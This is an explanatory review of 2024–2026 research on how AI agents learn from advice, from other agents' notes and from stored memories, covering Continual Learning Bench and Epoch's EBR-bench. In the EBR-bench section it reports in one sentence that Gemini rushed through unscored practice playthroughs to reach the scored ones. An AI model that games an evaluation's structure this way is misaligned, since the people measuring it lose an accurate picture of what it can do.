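People who start a new job rarely have to work out its rules alone, because they can learn from their colleagues' mistakes. An AI expense checker could learn by imitation, watching a colleague and copying what she does. She could also give it advice, such as that the finance department never accepts undated receipts. Teaching goes further than advice, because a teacher chooses what to say or show based on what the learner has not yet understood. Knowledge can also accumulate over generations if each checker improves the notes it inherited and passes them on. The psychologist Michael Tomasello called this process a ratchet. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that it needs both new ideas and a stable way of passing knowledge on.

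### Weighing a message against experience

Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, compared how people and a computer model use advice. The study's ten video games look like grids of coloured squares and come without instructions. Players have to find out which squares are deadly, which they can push or collect, and how to win. Each game has four levels, and players have a limited number of lives (the paper gives both 10 and 15).

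The computer model keeps 20 guesses about the rules. Each guess is a small program that can run the game. The model weighs a guess *T* by its own experience *E* and by the message *L* that an earlier player left:

*P*(*T* | *E*, *L*) ∝ *P*(*E* | *T*) × *P*(*L* | *T*) × *P*(*T*).

The term on the left is the probability of the guessed rules given both kinds of evidence. *P*(*T*) is a starting preference for games with few rules. To estimate *P*(*E* | *T*), the model repeats its past moves under the guessed rules, 20 times each, and counts how often the same things happen. *P*(*L* | *T*) is the probability that someone who believed these rules would write this message.

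Suppose a player has not yet touched a yellow square and thinks it equally likely to be deadly or harmless. The player then reads the message, which says to avoid yellow. If someone who believed that yellow kills would be 20 times as likely to write this as someone who did not, the probability that yellow is deadly rises from 50% to 95%. If the player then touches yellow and survives, *P*(*E* | *T*) for the deadly rule drops to almost nothing, which outweighs the advice. But a player who trusts the warning may never touch yellow, and so never find out that the warning was wrong.

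In this system, a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, estimates how likely a message is under each set of rules, suggests rules to try based on the message, and writes advice for the next player. The rest of the system runs the simulated games, updates the guesses about the rules, and plans moves that could either win or help show which guess is right. The system has an advantage over human players because it receives a list of objects and positions instead of a picture, and because it writes its guesses in the same programming language as the games, so the correct rules are always among the possibilities.

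Without this machinery, Llama usually failed to complete a single level in seven of the ten games, even when the researchers prompted it to reason and keep notes. Human advice did not help it significantly. However, Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models may be able to build some of this machinery themselves. In the PRO-LONG trial, for example, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own program to predict how patrols would move.

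### How much the advice helped

In the experiment, 120 people each played five of the games. One group of 40 learned only from playing. Another 40 also read a message from an earlier human player, and the last 40 read one from the computer model. Each message came from a single player, and participants could consult it during the game. The researchers ran the computer model 20 times per game under the same three conditions.

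With human advice, the median number of attempts needed fell from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the model. The researchers also scored players from 0 to 1, with higher scores for completing levels and for doing so quickly. Human advice raised this score by 0.12 for people and 0.04 for the model. The model's advice raised it by 0.15 for people and 0.09 for the model. The difference between 0.12 and 0.15 could easily be chance, so the model's advice was about as useful to people as advice from another person.

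Warnings were especially valuable. In four of the games, players who received them died 37% to 67% less often. Advice helped people least in games that depended on fast reactions, which they had to practise for themselves.

About 11% of the human messages contained errors. In one game, a message wrongly told a human player and a simulated player that green blocks were dangerous. Both avoided the blocks for the first three rounds, while other players touched them five times on average. These are only two cases, but they show the trap in the yellow-square example. Colas and colleagues accept that their model needs a way to judge whether advice is reliable.

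The model learned more from messages like its own than from human ones. People wrote things like "orange is like terminator", which other people could use but the model found hard to interpret. The researchers also had the model write advice based on recordings of human play, and this advice also helped simulated players more than human messages did. They conclude that the difference is due to style, not knowledge. But the model may have worked out more from a recording than the person who played the game, so knowledge could still play a part. The model also describes the rules without considering what a particular learner already knows, so its messages are advice rather than teaching in the sense used here.

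### What a chain of players loses

Colas and colleagues also tested whether knowledge builds up. They ran chains of ten simulated players, each of whom had two lives and then left a message for the next. Results improved in all eight games that the first player had not already mastered, although two had occasional setbacks. In one of those two, two strategies could work, and a message that described only one steered later players away from the other.

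This comparison was with the first player in the chain, who had only two lives, so it does not show whether a chain learns as much as one player with the same total experience. Liu (2026) tested this in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, posted in November, using ordinary language-model agents with no special machinery for learning rules.

Liu built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. In one, lamps show how the player must set two dials, and everything stops if the player starts a timed operation and does not finish it correctly within three moves. The layout changes with every life, so only the rules are worth passing on, and they fit in a 300-character note. With a note from the designer, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached the goal in 95.8% of lives, compared with 0.6% without one.

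Liu then compared a single agent that played eight lives and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that played one life each and inherited only a 300-character note. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight lives, the chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four. Depending on the model, 19% to 48% of what an agent gained from its full history was lost in the notes.

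Agents that inherited the complete record did as well as the single agent, so changing players did not cause the loss. Most of it came from writing each note from only the previous note and one new life. When the writer could consult the records of all earlier lives, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was largest. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol then stated 47% of the rules in its notes, up from 24%. Telling writers to record evidence or keep a structured list changed little. A rule that takes several lives to notice never gets into the note if each writer sees only one of those lives. The same can happen to a single agent whose harness repeatedly summarises its own summaries.

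People may lose less than agents do when learning is split among several players. Liu reports that in a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, chains of eight people, each with two lives, learned unfamiliar games about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. These were not the games the agents played, so the results are not directly comparable.

### Notes from other agents at work

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested whether agents can use each other's experience on more practical tasks. *XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a shared store of lessons from successful and failed attempts, and tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 301 questions that require several steps and tool use.

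Luna answered 48.2% of questions correctly with no lessons, 46.8% with only lessons from its own past, 50.8% with only the shared store, and 52.2% with both. The researchers write that an agent's own experience contributed more than shared experience, but in these figures shared experience contributed more. When they stopped ranking lessons by how well they had worked before, the score fell back to 48.2%, which suggests that agents need to know which advice has a good record. The gain from 48.2% to 52.2% was only 12 questions, so some of it may be luck. With each of the five other memory systems in the comparison, Luna scored lower than with no memory.

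Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, studied agents that serve different users. One user's agent may know a good way to complete a form that another's has never seen. The researchers let the agents share procedures but kept each user's preferences private. On a test of website navigation, sharing raised the proportion of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points across four models, compared with agents that used only their own experience. The test favoured sharing because the agents' own experience did not include the website being tested. On a coding test, the gains ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 points.

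Agents usually did worse when they shared preferences as well as procedures than when they shared procedures alone. On the coding test, Google's Gemma 4 scored 57.6 with shared procedures and private preferences, but 50.1 when it could also see other users' preferences, even though labels showed whose they were. It scored 56.9 with only its own user's preferences. An agent that learns from another has to separate how a task is done from how the other agent's user likes it done, and in this study the researchers' software mostly did this for the agents.

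### Forty conversations with the same person

Social learning can also mean learning about other people. In *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, Goel and Zhu (2025) had each pair of characters hold 40 conversations. In each conversation, each character had a private goal, such as persuading a friend to watch a particular film. GPT-4 rated each character from 0 to 10 on how far it achieved its goal and how believable it was.

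GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 all got worse at achieving their goals when they received the full text of every earlier conversation, and GPT-4o declined most. The agents confused themselves with the other character and mixed up old goals with current ones. People who played against a language-model character did well throughout.

The decline came mostly from the agents' difficulty in handling a long record. When they received a summary of 200 to 300 words per conversation instead of the full text, GPT-4o and Gemini stayed close to the maximum, and Llama declined much less. Some scenarios also became harder as they recurred, since a friend who has already given to one charity may refuse the next.

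The agents could handle most of the conversations without any knowledge of the past, so their high scores with summaries are not evidence that they learned from their partners. Goel and Zhu therefore wrote five more scenarios that required this knowledge. People still scored high, but the agents' average goal scores fell to between 6.6 and 6.9, even with summaries. GPT-4o scored 6.9 with summaries and 5.9 without any memory, so it made some use of what it had learned.

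One person clearly used memory to imitate another character. In the second conversation, the other character suggested watching its film that night and the person's choice the next, and offered to buy pizza. Thirty conversations later, the person settled a similar disagreement by making the same two offers. Goel and Zhu chose this example to illustrate human skill, so it doesn't show how often people do this. The agents were all based on models from 2024, and current models may score much higher.

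### Training a small model on its own interactions

In these experiments, the models' weights stayed fixed. *Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence* (Luo, 2026), posted in June, describes a system that updates a model's weights. Alibaba's small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B took part in scenes with several simulated characters, such as organising a team lunch or a birthday party on a tight budget. The system turned records of these scenes into examples of better and worse behaviour, trained the model on them, and then gave it more practice. It trained the choice of action separately from the wording, because a polite reply may do nothing to get lunch organised.

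Each model then went through 45 episodes. To pass, it had to complete at least half of an episode's sub-goals and reach a minimum overall social score.

| Measure | Qwen before training | Qwen after training | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-goals completed | 43.6% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Episodes passed | 37.8% | 64.4% | 60.0% |
| Understanding (0 to 1) | 0.584 | 0.651 | 0.748 |
| Effectiveness of actions (−1 to 1) | 0.134 | 0.264 | 0.400 |
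| Overall social score (0 to 1) | 0.576 | 0.641 | 0.715 |

Training raised the number of passes from 17 to 29, which is probably a real improvement. The trained model leads Gemini by only two episodes, and Gemini did better on the last three measures. Luo developed both the training method and the test, and the test may favour a model that has practised on similar scenes.

Luo also claims that the trained model forgot nothing as the scenes became harder, since it passed 83% of the easiest ones, or five episodes out of six, in all three rounds of testing. But on the same scenes, the untrained Qwen rose from 0% to 50% and Gemini fell from 50% to 17%, although neither was trained between rounds. Chance alone can therefore change these figures substantially.

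The training was also fragile. When Luo combined actions and wording into one training signal, or lowered the quality threshold for training examples from 0.7 to 0.5, the model passed no episodes. Luo concludes that social learning needs reliable evidence about what worked, but the failed versions may also have no longer been able to produce usable replies. The study is evidence that a model can improve through practice with others, but it does not test whether the model can learn from their advice.

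### Do language models only pass on human culture?

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, see language models as a way of passing on human culture. Like a library, a model gives people easy access to what others have written. Farrell and colleagues took a similar view in 2025. A model can give good advice about where to find mushrooms because foragers wrote down what they knew, but it hasn't learned from a forager as an apprentice would. Yiu and colleagues accept that a system can learn a lot through imitation, including grammar, but they think children can also innovate, which the models of 2023 could not.

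Liu's experiment is evidence against a strong version of this view. The hidden worlds use invented words, so the models cannot have learned their rules from training text. An agent that worked out a rule and wrote it in a note passed on its own discovery, and the next agent could use it. The view is more convincing as an account of where models get most of their knowledge than as a limit on what agents can learn from each other.

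Groups of agents can also settle on shared conventions without being told which to choose. Ashery and colleagues tested this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) with a game in which pairs of agents earn points by choosing the same name. Over many rounds, whole groups came to use one name. When the options were Q and M, the group settled on M in all 40 runs, and when agents could use the whole alphabet, they preferred A before they had any experience of the game. Shared habits from training may therefore have decided much of what the agents agreed on.

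*GlossoGen* (2026) reports that agents invented new languages for working together, and that some of these languages passed to new agents that could not have built them alone. This result is harder to explain by shared habits.

Advice does not always spread useful behaviour. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents repeatedly decided how much to donate to one another. After each generation, the more successful half survived and gave advice to newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o.

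The largest group studied so far is on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with over two million registered accounts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that votes and interactions with other agents hardly changed what agents there wrote. No lasting leaders emerged, and agents did not agree on who was influential. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, adopted the customs of particular communities, and objected when others broke those customs.

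The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. An agent can post more often and follow a community's usual format without changing its opinions or interests. But *MoltNet* also found that the content of posts shifted after upvotes, which is harder to reconcile with the other result.

Li, Li and Zhou attribute the lack of a stable shared culture to the absence of shared memory. *TerraLingua* (2026) offers some support for this. In its simulated world, agents built on one another's work when they had lasting shared objects, limited abilities and pressure from their environment. Without the right combination of these, their societies collapsed or stopped developing. If the same is true of Moltbook, its agents may learn little from one another partly because they have no common record to improve.

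## Continual Learning Bench: do stored memories make an agent better?

An agent can keep a record of its past work without benefiting from it. Continual Learning Bench, released in June 2026, measures the benefit by comparing two runs through each sequence of related problems. The agent keeps its experience throughout one run and is reset before every problem in the other.

### Where agents keep what they remember

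*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* distinguishes systems that learn within the context of one session, systems that write to an external store, and systems that change their weights during use. Most memory products belong to the first two groups and use a few basic methods.

The harness can leave the whole history in the context window. The model then has every earlier message and result verbatim, but the text keeps growing, and the model has to process it again with each new request. Compaction limits this growth by summarising older text. Alternatively, the model can write a file of notes, which the harness puts before the next task.

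A searchable store holds many entries, and the harness puts only the most relevant ones into the prompt. It usually finds them by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes for each text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Mem0, a widely tested system of this kind, picks out facts as the agent works and saves them as short entries.

With all of these methods, the model reads its memories as text. A chatbot can greet a returning user by name because the harness puts the name in the prompt.

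### How an agent can lose a fact

Suppose a manager tells an agent that checks expenses on Monday that the hotel limit in London has risen from £150 to £180. The agent has to store this change, but a compaction summary might record only that the manager discussed hotel limits, and a carelessly written note might give £180 as the limit everywhere.

On Thursday, an employee claims £170 for a room near King's Cross station. The claim doesn't contain the words "London" or "limit", so the search may retrieve notes on similar claims and miss the one about the new limit. Even when the right note is in the prompt, the model may fail to apply it.

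The old limit can also cause errors. If the system only adds notes, the store now holds both the £150 limit and the £180 limit, and the search may return either. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (Xiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example of this problem. An agent sorts numbers in descending order and notes that larger numbers go first. The next task requires ascending order, so the note leads to a mistake. The agent then writes a note with the opposite advice, but the first note stays in the store and misleads it again.

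Deletion can fail too. If the company abolishes the limit, someone has to remove the note, any summary that repeats it and any rule the agent derived from it. Deleting too much is just as easy, for example if a clean-up of old hotel notes also removes the rule that receipts need a date.

### Remembering a fact and using it

Recall tests give an agent a long history and then a question that the history answers. *SCLATE* (2026), a system for training and testing agents, splits existing recall tests into sessions on different simulated days and shuts the agent down between sessions, so that the answer has to come from stored memory.

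MemoryAgentBench, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, gives an agent information piece by piece and tests four competencies. The first is accurate retrieval, which for the expense checker would mean quoting the £180 limit. The second is test-time learning, such as picking up a new way of coding claims from examples. The third is long-range understanding, such as describing how the travel policy changed over a year. The fourth is dealing with outdated information, such as using the £180 limit instead of the old £150 one.

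An agent could answer such questions well and still reject the £170 claim, because the claim doesn't indicate what to look for, as a question about the limit does. MemoryArena, another 2026 benchmark, therefore tests memory through linked tasks. According to Xiao and colleagues, it covers travel planning, web shopping, web search, and reasoning in mathematics and physics, and each task has 2 to 16 interdependent parts. Its developers found that agents with high scores on recall tests did badly when they had to use earlier sessions to complete later ones.

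Xiao and colleagues ran newer models on MemoryArena in October. Keeping the full history helped GPT-5.5 much more than Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 36% of the gap between GPT-5.5's score without memory and a perfect score, but only 8% of the corresponding gap for Claude Opus 4.8.

### Six jobs with something to learn

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, argue that researchers can't test learning by stringing together problems from existing benchmarks, because those problems are meant to be independent. Solving one competition maths problem does little to help with the next. They therefore built six sequences, each with a hidden structure that the agent can discover and reuse. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help. (Epoch AI's *CL-bench* describes a different benchmark with almost the same name, from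 Tencent and Fudan University, which tests whether a model can use new knowledge given to it in the prompt.)

| Sequence | Problems | What the agent does | What it can learn and reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebase Adaptation | 19 | Fixes bugs in two Python projects | Where the main code is and how to run the tests |
| Cohort Studies | 20 | Estimates survival for 36 groups of patients with a fictional disease | How traits measured in different studies affect survival |
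| Database Exploration | 40 | Answers questions about an unfamiliar database of products and reviews | What the tables and columns contain |
| Exploitable Poker | 120 | Plays hands against one opponent at a time | The opponent's fixed habits |
| Sales Prediction | 12 | Forecasts furniture sales for the next five years | Growth rates and price effects that persist from year to year |
| Blind Spectrum Monitoring | 90 | Works out from radio scans which frequencies are in use | Transmitters that sometimes go silent for long periods |

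In Database Exploration, column names are cryptic abbreviations, such as "prc" for price. Prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. An agent that discovers this early can answer later questions with fewer queries. After question 20, the database changes. For instance, electronics gets a new price column, "prc_v2", while the old column remains with outdated prices. According to the paper, the agent has to detect the change. In the talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), however, Asawa says the agent is told about it, which would make the task easier. Either way, the agent has to work out which of its old notes are still correct.

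The feedback varies by task. In poker, the agent sees the chips won or lost and sometimes the opponent's cards. In programming it sees test results, and in sales forecasting it gets a score after each round. In Cohort Studies it gets no scores, so it can learn only by comparing one study with another.

### The gain from experience

A rising score isn't proof of learning, since later problems may be easier. A high score isn't either, because a strong model can do well without learning anything on the job. Asawa and colleagues therefore compare each system with itself. The gain on problem *t* is

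*g*ₜ = (reward with experience) − (reward after a reset).

The six sequences use different scales, so the researchers divide the average gain by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (*A* − *B*) / (*M* − *B*),

where *A* is the average reward with experience, *B* is the average reward with resets, and *M* is the maximum.

In Database Exploration, a correct answer scores 1 minus the share of the 15 allowed queries that the agent used, and a wrong answer scores 0. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.551 with experience and 0.205 with resets. Its normalised gain was (0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205), or 43.6% of the gap between its score with resets and a perfect score.

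Gain can mislead when the baseline is very poor. In Cohort Studies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of all 12 systems but also the lowest reward, because its estimates were bad with the notes and far worse without them. The researchers therefore also report a normalised reward, where 0% is GPT-5.4's score with resets and 100% is the maximum.

### Full history against memory systems

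The table gives the June paper's results for the three systems with the highest reward and a selection of the others. "Full history" means the context window held everything unless it ran out of room. ACE keeps a playbook of lessons, which it revises after each problem. The cost is for one run through all six sequences.

| System | Model | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
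| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |

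Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. With the same model, full history clearly beat the notepad and ACE, and ACE cost more than three times as much. The comparison with Mem0 is less clear because, with GPT-5.4, full history had a higher reward but practically the same gain, and the margins of error were 6 points for Mem0 and 9 for full history.

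The results also differ widely between the jobs, which the averages don't show. Among the systems that used GPT-5.4, full history had the highest reward on three of the six sequences but the highest gain on only one, Blind Spectrum Monitoring. Mem0 gained more than full history in Codebase Adaptation and Database Exploration. A search can easily retrieve a single fact, such as the location of a file or the meaning of a column. But an agent has to combine many observations to forecast sales or find a silent transmitter, and a short list of retrieved entries may leave some of them out.

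The poker results are the least reliable. The researchers ran each system's baseline only once, and their error margins for the gains on each sequence leave out the uncertainty in that baseline. In the baseline runs, where it started every hand afresh, GPT-5.4 won between about 65 and 142 big blinds (a standard poker bet) over the same 120 hands, depending on the harness. Every gain or loss that GPT-5.4 systems showed from experience was smaller than that spread. But one loss looks too large to be an accident. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds when it started every hand afresh and only 115 when it kept a notepad.

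Asawa suggests that a model may become confident in what it has already written down and have trouble revising it. The full history also preserves details whose importance becomes clear only later. Liu's experiment with chains of agents supports keeping the full history, because notes improved when their writers could consult the records of all earlier lives. But in *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, agents based on models from 2024 did much better with summaries than with the full text of their conversations. Keeping everything may help only when a model can handle a long record.

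### Too much weight on the last result, too little on earlier ones

Asawa and colleagues describe two failures in detail. In Sales Prediction, one agent decided that its sales forecast for a bed frame in New York had been too high, so for the next round it predicted almost flat sales of about 230 a year. When its overall score slipped from 0.945 to 0.936, it decided that the new forecast had been too low. Its next forecast started at 321 and grew by about 16% a year, to 580. Demand had a stable long-run trend, and by this point the agent had several years of data to estimate it from, but it corrected for its latest error instead.

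In Cohort Studies, an agent failed to use what it had already found. At study 15, the data lacked the variables that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups, including family history and the level of a protein. The agent had seen these variables in earlier studies, but it decided that the groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the current study's three average survival figures. It scored 0.005, and using those averages for all 36 groups would have scored 0.

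These are single transcripts that the researchers chose as illustrations, so they don't show how common either failure is. For a broader measure, they split the gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first problem after the conditions change, when the agent can rely only on older experience. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow, when it can also learn from the new conditions.

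Xiao and colleagues made the same split with newer models. Stability contributed about 1 percentage point to the average gain from full history, and plasticity contributed about 23. With Mem0 and ACE, stability's contribution was slightly negative. Part of the imbalance arises because each change has only one first problem and many later ones. But the negative contributions mean that, on average, older memories slightly hurt performance when conditions changed.

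The order of the problems affects such measurements. The same agent may seem to learn quickly if it gets five similar problems in a row and to forget if researchers spread them out. Continual Learning Bench reduces this effect by shuffling the problems within each stage. AgentCL, a benchmark that Shu and colleagues also posted in June 2026, controls the order of tasks to test what carries over between them, and separately measures how well agents learn new things and keep old ones. *Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026), which cites AgentCL's argument for such controls, uses a fixed order of questions about a Formula 1 database and reports results from the later part of a long run separately from the average.

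### Memories that do harm

*Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (Huang and Ma, 2026) measured how often individual memories hurt an agent's performance. Huang and Ma took the stored memories of four systems partway through three of the benchmark's sequences and broke them into single claims. They had DeepSeek V4 Flash work on later problems with all the claims and again with one claim removed, five times for each claim. They counted a claim as harmful if the agent did reliably better without it.

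The share of claims that were harmful was 12% to 13% for Mem0, about 19% to 23% for ACE, and 26% to 33% for two systems that turn experience into reusable skills. By the researchers' statistical standard, only about 2.5% of claims with no effect should look harmful by chance, so most of these results are probably real. Some claims had gone out of date, some relied on information that the agent would not have the next time, and others did not fit the later tasks.

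A memory can still help when a minority of its claims are harmful. On these three sequences, all four systems did better on average with their memories than DeepSeek did without any, so the useful claims evidently outweighed the harmful ones.

A lesson that helps with one kind of work can also be wrong for another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this with an agent that repaired code. Over 27 sequences of tasks, the agent scored 0.063 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it retrieved only skills learned on the same kind of task than when it drew on one shared memory. With those task-specific skills, it also scored 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its memory. The shared memory was therefore slightly worse than no new memories, though a difference of 0.008 could be chance.

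### Newer models and better notes

The online leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, still listed only the same 12 systems in late November 2026. Its averages differ somewhat from the paper's. For later models, the best evidence comes from researchers who used the benchmark to test their own memory systems.

Xiao and colleagues reported these normalised gains in October. ReHarness is their own system, and "similar episodes" means the harness retrieved the complete records of the five most similar earlier problems.

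| Memory | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 19.1% | 29.9% | 23.4% |
| Similar episodes | 16.5% | 26.8% | 19.0% |
| Mem0 | 10.3% | 22.0% | 9.2% |
| ACE | 4.2% | 8.8% | 3.6% |
| ReHarness | 21.7% | 31.7% | 23.3% |

Full history beat Mem0 and ACE with all three models. Huang and Ma tested four other models, and full history gained more than Mem0 with all four and more than ACE with three. Its advantage over Mem0, which was doubtful in June, therefore looks real on average. But when Huang and Ma used GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained more than full history in Database Exploration and Codebase Adaptation, as it had in the original study.

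ReHarness tries to fix notes that turn out to be wrong. After each problem, a model rereads the notes the agent used and the records of the problems they came from, then rewrites the notes using the new result. In Database Exploration, one agent had noted that the correct prices were in the "prc" column. After the database changed, this note led the agent to ignore "prc_v2" and give a wrong answer. ReHarness then replaced the note with advice to list every column that seemed to contain prices and not to assume which one was right. When the agent next retrieved the note, it checked both columns and found the answer in two queries.

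Without these revisions, Claude's gain fell from 21.7% to 14.4%, below the gain from full history. Even with the revisions, Claude gained almost nothing from experience in poker. Luck can make the result of a poker hand a poor guide to how well it was played, so a system that rewrites its notes after every result may be learning from chance.

Huang and Ma's system, RIKA, is stricter about what it accepts. If an agent inspects a table and sees that a column contains order amounts, RIKA makes this claim available at once. A generalisation, such as a rule that pending orders never count as revenue, becomes available only after later problems have supplied enough support, normally three more pieces of evidence for it than against it. RIKA withdraws a claim if contrary evidence brings it back below the threshold, and eventually deletes it if it stays there. RIKA had a higher average score than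 full history with all four models.

Both teams tested systems they had built themselves. On this benchmark, ReHarness beat full history by less than 3 percentage points with Claude and GPT-5.5, and did not beat it with Gemini. The results are still evidence that memory systems don't have to do worse than a plain record. They also suggest that agents benefit from checking their notes against the original evidence.

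Memory systems did better in a different test than the June results would suggest. *SCLATE* reports that over 346 rounds, all ten models scored higher with any kind of memory than with none. Adding a separate memory system to the one already built into the harness lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons and left it unchanged or raised it in the other 39.

Cost may eventually make shorter memories preferable. In one run through Continual Learning Bench with Claude, keeping the full history used 142 million tokens and cost about $314, while ReHarness used 42 million and cost about $254. Retrieving five similar episodes cost $85. The benchmark's sequences have at most 120 problems, and an employee may handle that many expense claims in a week. Eventually, a full history will no longer fit in the context window.

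### How much was there to learn?

The best system in the June paper had a gain of 25.4%, but this doesn't mean it learned a quarter of what it could have. In Database Exploration, a perfect score requires answering every question correctly without a single query. Even an agent that knew every table would normally need one query to count the verified purchases, which limits it to 14/15 of the maximum for that question. In Codebase Adaptation, a perfect score requires fixing every bug in one step. The poker maximum comes from a simulated expert who knows each opponent's strategy from the first hand, before anyone could have learned it.

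The critics compare agents with human workers, but neither the paper nor the leaderboard gives human scores. Snorkel AI says it is helping to measure human performance on some of the tasks. A data engineer might learn the database much faster than Claude Code did, or might also keep using the old price column for a while after the change.

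## Earthborne Rangers: does practice improve an agent's play?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, has tested whether AI agents and people get better at a difficult board game by playing it repeatedly. When Epoch released this benchmark, EBR-bench, in July 2026, it had found no sign that models improved. By October, some models did improve with practice, though Epoch had revised the test several times in between.

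Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) calls this ability learning on the fly, and notes that models usually do it through in-context learning. It matters for safety as well as for work, because if a model can pick up new abilities after its release, tests before release can't establish the limit of what it can do.

### An obscure game played with cards

In Earthborne Rangers, the player explores a wilderness, deals with obstacles and hostile creatures, and pursues missions. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* gives several reasons for choosing the game. It is fairly obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised good play during training. It consists almost entirely of cards, so a model should not fail just because it is bad at reading images or judging positions. It also requires long-term strategy to choose a deck and tactics to use it from turn to turn.

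The benchmark uses only the first five of the 20 to 25 days in the game's story. An experienced person needs two to four hours to play those five days once, and may need dozens of playthroughs to master the game. Players score one point for each of 21 objectives, which include completed missions and notable events. The agent gets a short version of the rules, a tool for looking up cards, a map, and a folder for notes. It has to discover the objectives itself.

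Each playthrough starts the story from the beginning. The harness has to compact the agent's record several times during a playthrough, so the agent can carry lessons into the next one only through its notes and the summaries.

### No improvement over 30 playthroughs

Ou and Burnham (2026), in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play the game 30 times each. They told the models that only the last 20% of playthroughs would count, and encouraged them to take notes and learn from mistakes. Scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 points one experienced human player had achieved. Gemini ended playthroughs 21 to 24 as fast as it could to reach the scored ones.

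Much of the trouble came from a rule called fatigue. When a creature or obstacle harms the player, cards move from the top of the player's deck to a separate pile, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The deck is therefore the player's health, remaining time and supply of cards. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue and gets about 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 cards per round and gets 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lose 2.1 cards per round and get about 7.7 rounds.

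These figures fit a simple formula. If *f* is the average fatigue per round, a deck of 24 cards lasts

*R* = 24/(1 + *f*)

rounds, as it would if the player also used up one card per round in the normal course of play. By this formula, a model that cut its fatigue from 2.1 to 1.4 would get 10 rounds a day instead of 7.7, or almost a third more time to complete missions. An expert does this by neutralising threats cheaply before going after an objective. The models often rushed towards objectives, took avoidable fatigue, and left useful cards unplayed, and they were still doing so after many playthroughs.

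The models also experimented very little with their decks. Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck by choosing among four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, which gives 32 basic types, plus many finer variations. Ou and Burnham estimate that the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. A player with dozens of practice games should try many types to learn which are better, but each model used one type in at least half of its practice games, and some never tried another. The older models GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many types as Opus 4.8.

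To test whether poor notes were the problem, Ou and Burnham gave the models a guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. It raised scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives, depending on the model. They considered this gain modest for what was practically an answer key, and it suggests that the models also had trouble applying good advice. Epoch later wrote a better guide, which recommends a particular deck and lists the steps to a high score. It helped more, so the small effect in July was partly due to the first guide. But the later result is not evidence that models understand general advice, because following a list of steps takes less understanding than working out a plan from principles.

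Ou and Burnham concluded that AI systems remain fairly limited by what their training covered. They acknowledged that a different harness might improve the models' performance, although Claude Code, Codex and code execution made no significant difference in a few informal trials.

### Thirteen people and an outside audit

The expert score of 20 came from one player's account of a recent game. For a better comparison, Epoch recruited 15 people between 15 July and 15 August from the developers' friends and professional contacts. Two dropped out early. The other 13 had varying experience with this game and with games in general, so their average is not a beginner's score.

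Epoch paid the human participants $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for reaching 10 objectives and 50% for reaching 15. It described reaching 10 as "better than AI", which indicates how weak it considered the models at the time. The participants used a text interface built on the same game engine as the agents' interface. They had ten playthroughs, of which the last two counted, but could finish early if they announced beforehand that their next two games would be scored. The highest human score so far is 21 out of 21. Epoch has since removed the detailed human results from the benchmark's page, which now shows only the average and top human scores as lines on a chart.

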